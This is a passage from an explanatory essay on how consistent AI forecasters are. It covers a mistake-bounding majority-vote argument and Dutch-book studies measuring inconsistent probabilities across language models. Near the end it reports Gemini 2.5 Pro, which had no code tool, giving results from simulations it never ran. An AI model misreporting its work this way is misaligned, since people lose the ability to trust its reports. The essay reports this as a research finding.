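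Suppose an agent has 1,000 methods for answering a series of yes-or-no questions, and one of them is always right. For each question, the agent runs the methods that have never been wrong and gives the majority's answer. Each time the agent makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining methods were also wrong, and it drops them. It therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions there are.

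This takes about 1,000 times as much computing as a single method. More elaborate versions work when no method is perfect. The approach doesn't help against someone with a trapdoor, because the agent would need the secret to copy that person's method.

How often an agent meets a hard question depends on who chooses the questions. Nobody designs the weather or ordinary price histories to be hard to forecast, but someone who wanted to make a superhuman agent look bad could keep asking it to factor products of large primes. We couldn't infer much from its failure rate on those questions about its answers on medicine or engineering.

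### How consistent are today's AI forecasters?

Current AI systems can be inefficient on much easier questions. Researchers can test for this by treating the systems' stated probabilities as prices and looking for arbitrage, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) introduced tests based on rules such as the requirement that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed measuring inconsistency by the size of the best Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) then applied this measure to 15 language models.

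They asked each model about the next day's return on a share, for 100 combinations of share and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 possible groupings of them, each in a separate session. In one unusually inconsistent case, a model gave a probability of 40.00 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise, and 81.67 percent to one or the other. Somebody who bought the two separate bets, each paying $1, for a total of 78.33 cents and sold the combined bet for 81.67 cents would make 3.34 cents whatever happened.

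The average guaranteed profit per dollar that the bets could pay ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models included some released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy varied much less than consistency across the models, though the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Nobody could trade at these prices, so the profits only measure inconsistency. The study covered only share returns.

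Random variation doesn't explain much of the inconsistency, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repeats 95 percent of the time. Its answers became less consistent when the researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as the user's phone battery being at 70 percent. But when they asked all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern for questions about politics, technology and other events. The study tested three models on 30 sets of related questions each. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 percent of the sets and Gemma 4 in one of the 30. These samples are small.

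It isn't obvious that answers from separate chats should count as one agent's beliefs, since the model can't see its other answers. But somebody who can open as many chats as they like can find the inconsistencies just as easily.

Giving a model more ways to compute can also improve its probabilities. In another test, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify made-up proteins from experimental results, a task whose probabilities were too complicated to calculate exactly. The model correctly determined that it needed to run a simulation, but without a tool for running code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With the tool, its probabilities came close to the correct ones.

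These studies are good evidence that some current models aren't efficient relative to a person with a calculator. They don't measure a computational limit, because there are only four possible ranges of returns and a computer can check the answers immediately. Questions that linked 20 days of returns would involve 4²⁰ outcomes, or about a trillion, and each extra day would multiply that by four. As with bets on horse races, inconsistencies that involve many questions at once could then be too hard for anyone to find, so a better forecaster could remove all the easy ones and still have those left.
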